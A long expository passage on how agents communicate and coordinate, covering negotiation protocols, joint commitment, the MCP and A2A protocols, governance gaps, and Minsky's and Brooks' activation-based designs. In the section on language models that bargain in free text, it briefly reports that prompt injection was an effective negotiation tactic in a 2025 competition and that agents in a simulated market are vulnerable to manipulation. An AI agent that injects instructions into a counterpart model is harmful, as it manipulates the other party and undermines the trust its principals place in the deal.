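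The rule can also fail at the last step. Suppose only (8,5) and (5,8) remain and each agent offers the one it prefers. Both have a risk of 3/8, so both should concede and toss a coin for the result. But an agent that expects the other to follow the rule does better by standing firm, and if both stand firm they get nothing. Endriss describes a simpler protocol that avoids this problem, in which each agent submits one proposal and the proposal with the higher product wins, but he also asks why anyone would agree to use it.

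Agents can follow the protocol exactly and still cheat by misstating their circumstances beforehand. In an example from the slides, two postal workers, Ann and Bob, each have letters for the same two addresses, one at distance 2 from the post office and one at distance 1. Alone, each would walk 6 units. If they divide the addresses, the one who takes the near address saves 4 and the other saves 2, so honest workers toss a coin and expect to save 3 each. But if Bob hides his letter for the near address, then by his account he would walk only 4 alone, and taking the far address would save him nothing. The only deal with a positive product of savings gives him the near address, where he also delivers the hidden letter, so he saves 4 for certain.

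Better rules can remove some of these incentives. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that agents never benefit from lying in one class of tasks if they negotiate over lotteries in which one of them ends up with all the work. In this class, an extra job never adds more work for an agent that already has more to do. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also find that in a wider class, an agent often benefits from inventing tasks, even when it doesn't fully know the other's goals.

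### Why a teammate has to report failure

Agents with a common goal have no reason to cheat one another, but they can still fail for lack of a message. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, illustrate this with two drivers. B doesn't know the way to his own home. A thinks he can find it, so A will lead until B recognises the route. Each intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this. If A then realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he must give up his intention to lead, and the arrangement doesn't stop him from speeding off without B. Even considerate drivers can have trouble. If B pulls over with engine problems, A may conclude that B now knows the way, and B may be afraid to pull over because he foresees this. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, contrast a convoy with ordinary traffic, in which signs and rules coordinate the drivers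 without making them a team.

The missing element is a joint commitment. It can't be defined by treating the team as a single agent that keeps its goal until the members mutually believe that they have reached it or never can. Mutual belief means that each member believes it, each believes that the others believe it, and so on. The definition fails as soon as one member privately learns that the goal is impossible. That member has to drop the goal, so the team no longer has a mutual goal, even though the members don't yet mutually believe that it is impossible. Allowing the team to give up whenever mutual belief lapses would also fail, because any passing doubt would dissolve the agreement.

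Levesque and colleagues solve this with what they call a weak goal. A member has a weak goal if one of three things is true:

- it does not yet believe that the team has reached the goal, and wants the team to reach it
- it believes that the team has reached the goal, and wants this to become mutual belief
- it believes that the goal is impossible, and wants this to become mutual belief

Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that they have not yet reached it and that both want to. They must also keep mutually believing that each has at least the weak goal, until they mutually believe that they have reached the goal, that they cannot reach it, or that their reason for pursuing it no longer holds.

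The duty to report follows from this definition. Suppose robots B and C have agreed to move a crate across a river, with B bringing it to the middle of a bridge and C collecting it there. On the way, B learns that the bridge is closed for the day.

1. B can no longer pursue the delivery, because it believes that the delivery is impossible.
2. B and C do not yet mutually believe this, so the joint commitment still requires B to have the weak goal.
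3. B does not satisfy either of the first two conditions for a weak goal, which leaves the third.
4. B therefore has the goal of making it mutual belief that the delivery is impossible.
5. C is on the other side of the river and cannot see what B sees, so B has to send a message.

The same reasoning requires B to report a success that C can't observe. In the contract net, the final report does this. Levesque and colleagues use this requirement to explain why contracts normally specify something to deliver, and why it would be odd to hire someone merely to think about a problem. C also benefits from the rule, because it can count on B to tell it if B gives up, and so can keep driving towards the bridge without constantly checking.

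The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief, which is strictly impossible on a network that sometimes loses messages. B doesn't know that its warning arrived until C acknowledges it, C doesn't know that the acknowledgement arrived until B confirms it, and no finite number of confirmations is enough to establish mutual belief. Engineers usually settle for one or two acknowledgements and a time limit. The theory also gives agents no way to create trust. If either agent distrusts the other's intentions, or wrongly thinks that the other distrusts it, they have no mutual belief and hence no joint commitment.

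### Planning a dinner together

Joint commitment keeps a team together but leaves open how the members divide the work. Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, deal with that in their theory of SharedPlans. Their main example is a dinner. Kate will make an appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. According to the theory, the two have a collaborative plan if they have

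- a mutual belief about the recipe, meaning the set of actions that will produce the dinner
- individual intentions that the dinner succeed and that each other's parts succeed
- plans for the parts, either individual (the lasagna) or shared (the dessert)

The recipe can be incomplete. Kate may have decided on mushroom puffs without knowing how to make them, and the two may start cooking before they have settled the dessert. They can also contract out part of the work, for instance by buying the dessert.

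The theory indicates what the cooks have to tell each other. They must agree on the details of the dessert, because they will make it together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan layers his lasagna, but she needs to know when he will use the only large pan. If both plans require it at six o'clock, whoever notices has to speak up. Dan intends that Kate's part succeed, so he has a reason to speak up even if he could get to the pan first.

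An earlier version of SharedPlans lacked this commitment to the other's success. Levesque and colleagues criticised it because a member who privately discovered success or failure could leave without telling the others. Grosz and Kraus acknowledge that it did not adequately address commitment to the joint activity, and they added the intentions about each other's parts to fix this. The two theories now differ mostly in scope, since joint intentions concern when a team may stop and SharedPlans concern how it fills in a plan. Grosz and Kraus intended their definitions as a specification for designers, not for a program to execute directly.

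Both theories define teamwork by agents' beliefs and intentions, which observers can't verify from the messages, just as with FIPA's `inform`. But they can check some of the behaviour the theories prescribe. If B's log shows that it learned of the closure at 12:03 and sent nothing to C, B broke the rule, whatever it believed.

### What the messages have to express

Negotiation and planning both depend on references to earlier messages. If the dispatcher replies "agreed" while B has offers open for parcels 17 and 18, B cannot tell which parcel it has won. Smith put the contract name in every message for this reason, and FIPA's `in-reply-to` field serves the same purpose. The concession protocol can do without labels because each agent has only one proposal open at a time and both move in fixed rounds, but it would need them if messages could cross or arrive late.

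Many offers are also conditional. B may be willing to take parcel 17 only if A takes parcel 18, and B would not offer either half of that deal alone. Conditions make trades across several issues possible, such as a lower rent in return for a longer lease. They can also help when cautious agents are deadlocked because each is waiting for the other to commit first. B can go first at little risk by promising to deliver by 12:10 if it is handed the parcel. The robots could settle who takes a single parcel by inhibiting one another, but a signal that only lowers a rival's activity cannot express a condition.

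An offer is of little use if its sender can abandon it without penalty. A self-interested contractor could bid for every parcel and then deliver only the best-paid ones. Binding bids prevent this, but a strictly binding bid would require a robot to keep its promise even after the bridge had closed. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed a compromise in which the parties agree in advance how much a contractor must pay to withdraw. The contractor also needs a message to announce its withdrawal, because silence could mean a delay or a fault. Smith's protocol has a termination message for the manager but no equivalent for a contractor.

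Finally, a commitment has to be traceable to the agent that made it. If C's owner could send a bid of 1 minute in A's name, A would be bound by a promise it never made. The contract net has a field for the sender, which is enough when one firm owns every node. Between rivals, the sender would also have to prove its identity.

### Language models that bargain in free text

Ordinary language can express references, conditions, promises and withdrawals, so language models can bargain without a special protocol. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) tested this by recruiting 253 participants from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their results came mainly from the instructions. In the final round, each agent negotiated with every other, and the whole competition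 produced about 120,000 negotiations.

The final round had three scenarios. In one, a buyer and a seller haggled over the price of a chair, so any gain for one was an equal loss for the other. The other two, between a landlord and a tenant and between a recruiter and a job candidate, involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them. The researchers scored how much value an agent claimed for itself, how much the two created together, how the other side felt about the negotiation, and how many turns the negotiation took. Language models supplied the ratings of how the other side felt by answering a questionnaire, but their answers correlated moderately (r = 0.54) with those of people in a separate part of the study.

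Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached deals significantly more often in both kinds of scenario. In the scenarios with several issues, they also earned more points overall and created more value. When negotiations ended in a deal, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, while dominant agents claimed more. Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns.

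That explanation is plausible but not certain. Nobody assigned warmth at random, and people who wrote friendly instructions may also have written better ones in other respects. The comparison among completed deals is also uneven, because a warm agent may close a poor deal that a cold agent would have abandoned. GPT-4o-mini is a small model by 2026 standards, and stronger models may respond less to tone.

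The formal protocols have no equivalent to the effect of tone. A robot in the contract net can't make its bid of 7 more attractive by phrasing it kindly. In free text, everything in a message can affect the receiver, including the parts unrelated to the offer. Vaccaro and colleagues also report that prompt injection was among the effective strategies that ordinary negotiation theory does not fully explain. Prompt injection means writing text that the receiving model treats as an instruction. A dispatcher that only compares numbers in a slot for driving minutes would be immune to prompt injection.

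The agents negotiated in free text, but the researchers explicitly told each one that it could walk away, so that every negotiation would end with either a deal or no deal. Without such a rule, it can be hard to tell whether "that sounds good to me" is an acceptance or just encouragement.

*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes an open-source simulated market from Microsoft in which consumers' agents find suitable businesses, negotiate with them and complete transactions. The simulation uses synthetic consumers and businesses to measure how much both sides gain and how vulnerable the agents are to manipulation and bias. These vulnerabilities matter more there than in a one-to-one negotiation, because a misleading message can influence which businesses an agent considers before bargaining begins.

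## Current agent protocols and what they standardise

Before two language models can negotiate in free text, one has to find the other, connect to it and establish its identity. The protocols in use in late 2026 deal mainly with these practical matters, which Labrou and colleagues criticised the field for neglecting in 1999. The two most widely adopted are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects it to other agents. Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google announced A2A in April 2025. Both now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation.

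### MCP, between an agent and its tools

A language model by itself only produces text. *Explaining MCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes MCP as a standard for how the application around the model finds out what an outside system can do, requests an operation and receives a structured result. Without a common standard, developers have to write a separate connection for each pairing of application and tool, so five applications and twenty tools would need 100 connections. With MCP, each application needs one client and each tool needs one server, for a total of 25 components.

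Suppose that robot B's software includes a language model, and that the city offers its traffic data through an MCP server. B's application first requests the list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema that fixes the arguments. The model picks a tool and writes the arguments, and the application sends this request:

```
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
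  "params": {
    "name": "driving_time",
    "arguments": { "from": "depot", "to": "Mill Lane" }
  }
}
```

The first line refers to JSON-RPC, an older convention for calling a function on another machine. The server replies with the same `id`, and the application adds the answer (here, 4 minutes) to the text the model reads next.

MCP servers can also offer resources, such as files, and prompts, which are ready-made instructions for the model. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, list two features that let a server make requests of the client: sampling, which has the client's model generate text, and elicitation, which requests input from the user.

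MCP standardises how an application finds and calls a tool, but not what the tool does. One developer might name a tool `driving_time`, while another names a similar tool `eta` and includes the time it takes to park. The model can only learn the difference from the tools' free-text descriptions.

### One parcel through A2A

Now suppose that robots A, B and C belong to different companies and each has its own agent. In A2A, the dispatcher is the client, which requests a task, and each robot's agent is a remote agent, which may carry it out. The steps below follow version 1.0 of the protocol, as Rijo (2026) describes it in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*.

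The dispatcher first fetches each robot's Agent Card, a JSON file that the owner normally publishes at a standard location on its website. The card names the agent and its provider, lists the addresses where the agent accepts messages, and specifies how a client must authenticate. It also describes the agent's skills, with example requests and the formats it accepts. B's card might list "local delivery" as a skill.

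The card doesn't contain B's driving time to Mill Lane, so the dispatcher has to ask. It sends each robot a message, and each replies directly, with 7, 4 and 9 minutes. A2A has no equivalent of the contract net's announcement, bid and award, so the dispatcher compares the answers by whatever rule its owner gave it. It then asks B to make the delivery, and B's agent opens a task:

| Time | Sender | Content | Task state afterwards |
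|---|---|---|---|
| 12:01 | dispatcher | "Please deliver parcel 17 to 8 Mill Lane." | submitted |
| 12:01 | B | "What is the door code?" | input required |
| 12:02 | dispatcher | the code | working |
| 12:06 | B | delivery receipt | completed |

Every message has one or more parts, which can be text, raw bytes, a link or structured data. It also has a role, which shows whether the client or the remote agent sent it. The task has its own identifier, and a separate context identifier can group it with the earlier enquiry so that the fleet's owner can later find both. The receipt is an artifact, A2A's term for what a task produces. For longer jobs, the client can check the task's state periodically, keep a stream open, or provide an address where the remote agent can send updates.

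A task can also pause until the client supplies credentials, and it can end as failed, cancelled or rejected instead of completed. These states let a contractor report that it is withdrawing, for which Smith's protocol had no message. If the bridge to Mill Lane closes, B can set the task to failed and explain why in a message.

### "I can take this by Friday"

FIPA tried to standardise what a message means, whereas A2A standardises the message format and the task lifecycle. An A2A message has no performative, and its text part can hold any sentence, which the receiving language model has to interpret.

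Suppose that the dispatcher asks an outside courier about a second parcel, for a customer in another city. The courier's agent opens a task and replies. In abbreviated form, the task now looks like this:

```
{
  "id": "task-88",
  "contextId": "parcel-18",
  "status": {
    "state": "TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED",
    "message": {
      "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
      "parts": [
        { "text": "I can take this by Friday. Shall I go ahead?" }
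      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The first sentence could be a report of spare capacity, an offer or a promise, and "take" could mean collect or deliver. In FIPA ACL, the courier's agent would at least have had to choose between `inform`, `propose` and `agree`, although FIPA defines those acts in terms of beliefs and intentions that nobody can check.

If the dispatcher replies "Yes, please", the courier's agent sets the task to working. Anyone with the record can see what the courier's agent wrote, that the dispatcher accepted, and that the courier reported starting work. But the Agentic AI Foundation lists a task's parts as identifiers, a state, a history and artifacts, which don't include a deadline, and there is no state for an overdue task. If the parcel arrives on Sunday instead of Thursday, the courier's own agent still reports the task as completed.

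The protocol therefore records the sentence but not a promise. A human reader may well infer from the words that the courier made one, and would probably be right. With a commitment of the kind Munindar Singh proposed, the record would list the courier as debtor, the dispatcher as creditor and Friday as the deadline, so a simple program could report a violation at midnight.

In everyday use this matters little, because language models usually interpret such sentences correctly and developers don't have to write an ontology. It causes problems when two models interpret a sentence differently and neither detects the difference. For example, even if both models follow A2A correctly, the dispatcher's model might tell the customer to expect the parcel by Friday while the courier's model schedules the collection for Friday afternoon.

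### Putting the vocabulary back

A2A's developers left such rules out deliberately. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a generic task model can't define every rule for commerce and financial services, and trying to include them all would make the protocol harder to implement and slower to change. Groups that need more can write an extension. An agent lists the extensions it supports in its card, and the client requests one by its identifier. If an extension is required, both sides have to understand it before they continue. Couriers could use an extension to add a delivery deadline that software can read.

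Some industries have begun to write their own vocabularies. Google's *Developer's Guide to AI Agent Protocols* describes the Universal Commerce Protocol, which standardises the fields of requests and responses in online shopping and works over either A2A or MCP. A buyer's agent can thus use one format to order from five wholesalers. The Agent Payments Protocol covers payments. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) explains that the two protocols can be combined to capture cryptographic evidence that the user consented to a purchase. This comes close to a recorded commitment, but it covers only the buyer's consent and doesn't show what the seller promised, such as delivery by Friday.

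The Ad Context Protocol is a shared language for buying and selling advertising space, and it also runs over MCP or A2A. Hindustan Times' *AI-to-AI communication could change how ads are bought and sold* summarises a report on it by ADvendio, an advertising technology company. Two agents may agree on an advertising slot, but the deal still has to fit the agency's framework agreement, its spending commitments and the publisher's margin. A separate commercial layer handles these constraints. ADvendio sells to this industry and so has an interest in finding a need for such a layer, but it is sensible to distinguish agreeing on a slot from meeting the commercial constraints.

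Each industry is thus writing the kind of shared vocabulary that FIPA's ontology field required. Agents can now communicate without one, so an industry can limit its vocabulary to exchanges where a wrong guess costs money.

### ACP, ANP, Agora and NLIP

IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) addressed much the same problems as A2A and merged into it by August 2025, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (2026). Kang and Diponegoro write that ACP drew on FIPA's language and had typed performatives for proposing, accepting, rejecting and countering. If so, these performatives were not carried over into A2A's core, where messages have only roles and parts.

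The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) focuses on identity and routing. *A Survey of AI Agent Protocols* (2025) groups it with A2A as a protocol between agents, and classes MCP as a protocol between agents and resources. ANP uses decentralised identifiers, a web standard that lets an agent prove with a cryptographic key that it owns an identifier, without relying on a central registry. This guards against bids forged in another robot's name, but it does not define what a bid means.

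In Agora, by contrast, the agents negotiate the protocol themselves. They begin in natural language. If they often repeat an exchange, they write a document that fixes its format, and later messages refer to the document by a hash, a short code computed from its text. The dispatcher and robot B might discuss their first parcel in full sentences, but by the hundredth parcel exchange only a parcel number and a number of minutes. Ordinary code can process these later messages, which takes less computation than running a language model each time. The messages are still fully explicit, provided that someone keeps the document.

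The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP) comes from Ecma International, the standards body that publishes the specification behind JavaScript. It treats natural language as normal content and standardises the envelope around it, so it treats the question about Friday as A2A does. IBM's *What are AI agent protocols?* lists ACP, ANP and Agora among current protocols and cautions that many are at an early stage and not yet widely used.

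### Group decisions

Sometimes no single agent has the authority to decide, and a group has to do so together. Kang and Diponegoro examined whether current protocols support this. They compared the specifications of MCP, A2A, ACP, ANP and ERC-8004 (a draft standard for registering agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain) as of June 2026. From organisational theory, research on multi-agent systems and corporate governance standards, they derived six things a protocol would need to provide:

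- rules for admitting and removing members
- structured argument, in which agents can challenge one another's claims
- voting
- preservation of minority views in the final decision
- conditions under which a decision passes to a human
- a tamper-evident log from which someone can reconstruct the decision

They rated each protocol on each point as supported, partial or absent. Of the 30 ratings, 24 were absent, six partial and none supported. Voting, minority views and referral to a human were absent from all five protocols. A2A's only partial rating was for membership, because its cards establish that an agent exists but not that it belongs to a group. MCP's only partial rating was for its records. ACP got two, for its conversational roles and its bargaining messages.

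In their example, five agents have to decide whether a system design meets compliance rules. A security reviewer challenges the claim that it does, because there is no evidence that stored data is encrypted. The agents cast sealed votes, the reviewer's dissent stays in the record, and a human vice-president takes over if the agents' average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A can carry all these messages as text or data. However, software that implements only A2A could not check that the votes stayed sealed until all were cast, or detect if the dissent disappeared from the final report.

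The ratings cover only what the specifications contain, and Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that developers can build working governance systems on top of them. They also concede that "partial" is a matter of judgement, and they seem to apply it inconsistently to audit. They give MCP partial credit because its sessions keep state and its tools return structured responses, but give A2A none, although its tasks have identifiers, states and a history. A2A probably deserves partial credit too. They also treat ACP as a separate protocol about ten months after its merger. Neither problem affects the finding on voting and dissent.

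Kang and Diponegoro thought the gaps would be easiest to close in A2A, because its extensions can add new kinds of data and new task states, but they found that nobody had proposed an extension for governance. MCP would be a poor fit, because each agent would have to act as both client and server. They thought the gaps could narrow significantly within 6 to 12 months. But even a protocol that met all six requirements might not record the courier's promise, because the requirements don't cover commitments between individual agents.

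### How widely companies use them

The evidence that MCP is widely used is fairly strong. By February 2026, its software kits were getting 97 million downloads a month and developers had published more than 10,000 servers, according to AI Central. Downloads overstate the number of users, since automated systems often fetch the same package repeatedly, but competitors have also adopted the protocol. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* traces how OpenAI added MCP to its products one by one between March and September 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba launched platforms for business agents within two weeks of each other. The platforms run on different chips and models, but all three use MCP, according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition* (2026). Claims about MCP's benefits are less certain. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* found no primary source for the popular claim that MCP makes deployment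 40 to 60 per cent faster.

The Linux Foundation reported in April 2026 that the number of organisations supporting A2A had risen from more than 50 to more than 150 in a year, with production use in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations. Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud platforms. In August, A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) again gave the number of supporting organisations as over 150. These figures depend heavily on what counts as support, which can range from running the protocol daily to allowing the use of a logo, and both announcements come from the project's own side.

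Public Agent Cards are a more direct measure. *A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a page in an online directory of software interfaces, counts 421 providers that publish a card and rates only 258 of them as conforming to version 1.0. The second number is doubtful because the directory treats the field `supportedInterfaces` as an error. The Agentic AI Foundation lists that field among the changes that version 1.0 introduced, so a correct card could fail the test. Some of the real faults probably also come from changes to the protocol, since 36 providers still publish their card at a location that A2A abandoned in July 2025.

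A check of 28 large consumer and business domains, published on the personal site veda.ng, found no genuine Agent Card on any of them. The site notes that most of these companies don't offer an agent to strangers and have spent years keeping bots out. Companies can also use A2A internally or with selected partners without publishing a card, so a count of public cards misses some users. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a Salesforce executive says he was amazed at how quickly the industry aligned around MCP and A2A. But Emerton Data, a consultancy that automates business processes for clients one at a time, reports little demand for A2A and uses it much less than MCP, which it uses heavily.

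Another low figure appears in Rijo's A2A article of November 2026, where a picture caption puts the number of AI firms that use A2A at 5 out of 22. The caption gives no list of the firms, selection method or definition of use. The article lists seven companies as offering native support (Google, Amazon, Microsoft, ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP). The 22 may be a narrower group, perhaps in advertising, which the site covers, or "use" may mean more than support. Without the list of firms and a definition, the figure can't be used to estimate A2A's market share.

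France's competition regulator, the Autorité de la concurrence, warned in its opinion *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026) that a single company could come to control the standards on which agents depend. It recommended that standards for commerce be open and developed collaboratively. According to the opinion, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84 per cent of the world market for AI agents in May 2026. Google and Anthropic have given up sole ownership of their protocols. A2A's maintainers say that the Agentic AI Foundation protects it from the constraints of a single vendor, but the largest companies can still supply most of the engineers.

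### Private internals

A2A's designers assumed that a client would see only what a remote agent chooses to return. *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* calls this opaque execution and describes agents as collaborating "without needing to share their internal thoughts, plans, or tool implementations". The Agentic AI Foundation says the agent's memory and model stay hidden too. Companies have a commercial reason to want this, since a courier company that exposed its agent's plan might also reveal its other customers and the lowest price it would accept. Opaque execution also lets agents with entirely different designs work together, because neither depends on how the other is built.

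Passing activations between language models would require each company to know what the other was running, because the dispatcher's model could use the courier's key-value cache only if the two models had the same weights or a translation trained for that pair. The Agent Card has no standard field for this information. The cache could also reveal things that the courier's agent would have left out of a written reply. If the courier's prompt contained its lowest price, deleting the cache entries for that line might not hide it, because the entries for later tokens can contain information from it.

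Under opaque execution, A2A agents don't need to share their internals, but they may, and an A2A message can contain raw bytes. Two companies could send a cache this way and specify the model and format in an extension. A2A would deliver the bytes and track the task, but a third company's model probably couldn't use the activation signal they contain. Partners that run the same open-weight model under a contract could conceivably do this, but companies whose agents first connect through an Agent Card have no basis for it.

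## Agents that excite and inhibit one another

Agents from different companies cannot use activation signalling if the companies keep their agents' internals private. But within a single system, one designer or learning process can fit the parts to each other, and the parts may then need no messages at all. Marvin Minsky argued for this in *The Society of Mind* (1986), his theory of how simple processes could add up to a mind. Other researchers at MIT built robots and simulated creatures on related principles.

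### Minsky's case against a common language

Minsky developed the theory with Seymour Papert from the early 1970s, after they and their students had built a robot that copied structures made of children's blocks. The robot ran on hundreds of small programs with names like Move, See and Grasp, and Minsky's agents are about that size. His argument about how they communicate is spread over several works and runs roughly as follows:

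1. Each agent is simple and does only a few things.
2. Agents can inform one another with symbols only if they share conventions about what the symbols mean.
3. The fewer things two agents do, the less likely it is that anything in one corresponds to anything in the other, and the harder it is to translate between them.
4. Keeping definitions consistent across a great many agents is costly.
5. An agent can make use of another agent's effects without understanding how the other produces them.
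6. Agents should therefore arouse one another directly instead of exchanging symbols.

Premise 3, that small languages are harder to translate between than large ones, is the most surprising. In section 6.12, *Internal Communication*, Minsky explains that words in human languages have many meanings, so a translator can look for one that both languages share. If one agent only opens a gripper and another only compares colours, they have no shared meaning to find. Minsky doubted that the idea of meaning applies at this scale. For example, his agent Add turns on the agents Get and Put, and each then does the only thing its wiring allows.

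Minsky (1988), in *ONR Final Report 1988*, calls the relation in premise 5 exploitation. He describes it as more important than cooperation among specialised parts of a mind, because those parts use different internal representations and cannot understand one another.

The argument depends mostly on premise 1. Minsky accepted that the largest parts of a mind might handle a request such as "Get an apple and put it in the pail". The argument therefore doesn't apply to delivery robots that can parse a number, or to language models. Premise 4 also leaves out the work of making direct connections, which someone has to wire or the system has to learn.

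Carl Hewitt's actors, by contrast, are many small processes that can influence one another only by sending messages to each other's addresses. When a message arrives, the actor runs its own code. It can send further messages, create new actors and decide how to handle the next message.

Push Singh reports that Minsky and Papert considered most messages too complicated for simple agents to pass around freely. Actors can also be very small, so size alone doesn't explain the disagreement. A programmer decides which messages an actor accepts and can keep both ends of an exchange consistent, but Minsky was describing minds that grow through learning, without a programmer to do this.

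### How Get knows what to get

If Add only turns Get on, it is unclear why Get should fetch an apple instead of a fork. Section 21.4, *Communication among Agents*, answers that Get doesn't need information about which object to fetch, because its job is to turn on Find and Grasp at the right time. Only the agents that look for the object and grasp it need information about the apple, and they can obtain it without a message from Get.

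K-lines supply this information. In *K-Lines* (Minsky, 1979), a person who wants to remember an idea creates a K-line for it. Activating the K-line later turns on the agents that were active when it was created, which brings back a partial mental state resembling the original. *The Society of Mind*, a course presentation by Muco (2015), illustrates this with someone who paints red every tool needed to repair a bicycle, so that next time they can pick out the red tools. Muco notes that this would be a poor policy if taken literally.

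Hearn (2002), in *A K-Line-Based Language for Artificial Intelligence Programming*, shows how one agent could use K-lines to get another to pick up an apple:

1. The first agent activates the apple K-line, which puts the visual agents into the state they have when they see an apple.
2. It also activates an agent called `target`, and the visual agents store the apple state and `target` together.
3. It turns on the grasping agent.
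4. When a real apple comes into view, the visual agents return to the stored state, which turns `target` on again.
5. The grasping agent responds to `target` by grasping whatever the visual agents are attending to.

The grasping agent never receives a description of an apple, and the same procedure would work for a glass of water. Minsky called agents like `target` pronomes because they work like pronouns. After "look for an apple", a speaker can say "move the hand to its location" without naming the apple again.

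Hearn argues that this differs from sending a message because the visual agents' states already have their own function, seeing. But using them for communication can disrupt that function. If the visual agents are tracking a glass of water when another agent activates the apple K-line, any behaviour that depends on the glass may go wrong. Hearn's remedy is to give each role, such as `target`, its own copy of the visual agents, which other agents can load without disturbing the original. Such a copy mostly just holds information for other agents, as a message does, so the remedy weakens Hearn's distinction.

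Many agents have no direct link to one another and communicate over connection lines, shared bundles of wires. Each sender turns on a random subset of the wires, a scheme Calvin Mooers invented in 1947. With 100 wires and five wires per symbol, about 75 million symbols are possible. If ten symbols are present at once, about 40 wires are on, and a detector for an absent symbol will find all five of its wires on by chance about 1 per cent of the time. Neither senders nor receivers know at first what the wires mean, so the receivers have to guess, and the wires gradually acquire dependable local meanings. These meanings are conventions of a sort, but nobody publishes them, so a newly built agent would have to learn them from scratch.

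In Singh's account, the most common method involves no active communication. A paranome links several representations of the same thing, so a change in one immediately changes the others to match. A robot might represent a parcel's position both relative to its gripper and on a map of the depot. If a paranome links the two, the software that steers the wheels always has the current position without requesting it from the software that moves the arm.

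Minsky also gave inhibition a large role in learning from mistakes. Suppressors block an unproductive or dangerous action, while censors block the mental activity that usually leads to it. If robot B has repeatedly got stuck at a closed bridge, a suppressor would stop it from turning onto the bridge, and a censor would stop it from considering the route. Minsky suspected that knowledge of what not to do could make up most of what people know. This knowledge is hard to observe, because a route that B never considers does not show in its behaviour.

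Minsky proposed an internal language for complex descriptions. The sending part of the mind reconstructs an idea step by step in its own representation and emits a signal for each step. The receiver responds to each signal with a matching step in its own representation. Singh notes that the two must agree well enough on what the signals mean, so Minsky's proposal brought back shared conventions for when the structure of an idea matters.

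Few people have tried to implement much of the theory. *Building Grounded Abstractions for Artificial Intelligence Programming* (Hearn, 2001) describes simulated creatures that use K-line-like memories to catch moving prey and sort coloured blocks into matching boxes. This is good evidence that the mechanisms can control behaviour. But Hearn designed the networks by hand, and the creatures didn't learn by permanently changing them, so the simulation didn't test whether useful K-lines would form through experience. Minsky's theory depends on this happening, because learned K-lines are supposed to replace agreed definitions.

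### Layered robots and behaviour networks

Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, introduced a way of building robots in layers in 1986. A low layer might keep the robot away from obstacles, a second might make it wander, and a third might steer it towards a destination. Each layer consists of small machines connected by wires and runs all the time. A higher layer can intervene in a lower one in two ways:

- Suppression replaces the signal going into a machine with a different one for a fixed period.
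- Inhibition blocks the signal coming out of a machine for a fixed period.

Suppose robot B's wandering layer sends the robot's motors a heading of 90 degrees. The destination layer can suppress this by substituting a heading of 30 degrees. The motors respond as they would to any heading, and the wandering layer keeps producing headings. If the destination layer fails, its substitutions stop and B goes back to wandering.

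These robots combine explicit messages with activation signalling. *The Behavior Language* (Brooks, 1990) describes a programming language for an extended version of the design, in which behaviours share no data structures and communicate only by passing explicit messages. A heading in degrees is a simple explicit message. An inhibiting signal is closer to activation signalling, because the blocked machine has nothing to interpret and loses its effect on the rest of the robot.

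In Brooks's design, the engineer decides in advance which layer can override which. Maes (1989), in *How to Do the Right Thing*, instead let the choice of action emerge from excitation and inhibition among modules. Each module has a list of conditions that must hold before it can act, a list of facts that its action makes true and a list of facts that it makes false. It also has an activation level, which changes as follows in each cycle:

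```
new level = k × ( old level, or 0 if the module has just acted
                + input from the situation
                + input from the goals
                − input from protected goals
                + activation from other modules
                − inhibition from other modules )
```

The situation excites modules whose conditions already hold, and a goal excites modules that would achieve it. Protected goals, which the robot has already achieved, inhibit any module that would undo them. A module that can't yet act excites others that could supply its missing conditions, while one that can act excites those that its action would make possible. A module also inhibits others that would destroy a condition it needs. The factor k rescales the activation levels so their total stays constant.

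A module acts if all its conditions hold, its activation level has reached a threshold, and no other module that meets both requirements has a higher level. If no module qualifies, the threshold falls by 10 per cent for the next cycle. It returns to its starting value once a module has acted.

Suppose robot B has three modules and is at the depot. "Pick up" requires B to be at the depot, "drive" requires it to be holding the parcel, and "hand over" requires it to be holding the parcel at the customer's door. The goal supplies 70 units of activation, each true condition supplies 20, and the three modules' levels must add up to 60. In the first cycle, "hand over" receives 70 and "pick up" receives 20, which k reduces to 47 and 13. "Hand over" can't act yet, so in the next cycle it excites "pick up" and "drive". The level of "pick up" then rises to just under 22. The threshold, which started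 at 45, falls below that in the eighth cycle, and B picks up the parcel. The goal has influenced an action two steps before the delivery, although B never stores a plan.

A lower starting threshold makes the robot act sooner but gives activation less time to spread, so later steps have less influence on its choice. *Pronomes in Behavior Nets* also points out that the network has no ordinary variables to pass between modules. One module therefore cannot specify that "pick up" should apply to parcel 18. The designer has to provide a separate module for each parcel or define the action relative to the robot, for example as "pick up the parcel in front of me".

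### Three robots without a dispatcher

Mutual inhibition is another way to choose among the three robots with the parcel. In this arrangement, which Minsky called cross-exclusion, every agent in a group inhibits all the others. The agents that start out weaker therefore lose strength, inhibit the strongest one less and soon become inactive.

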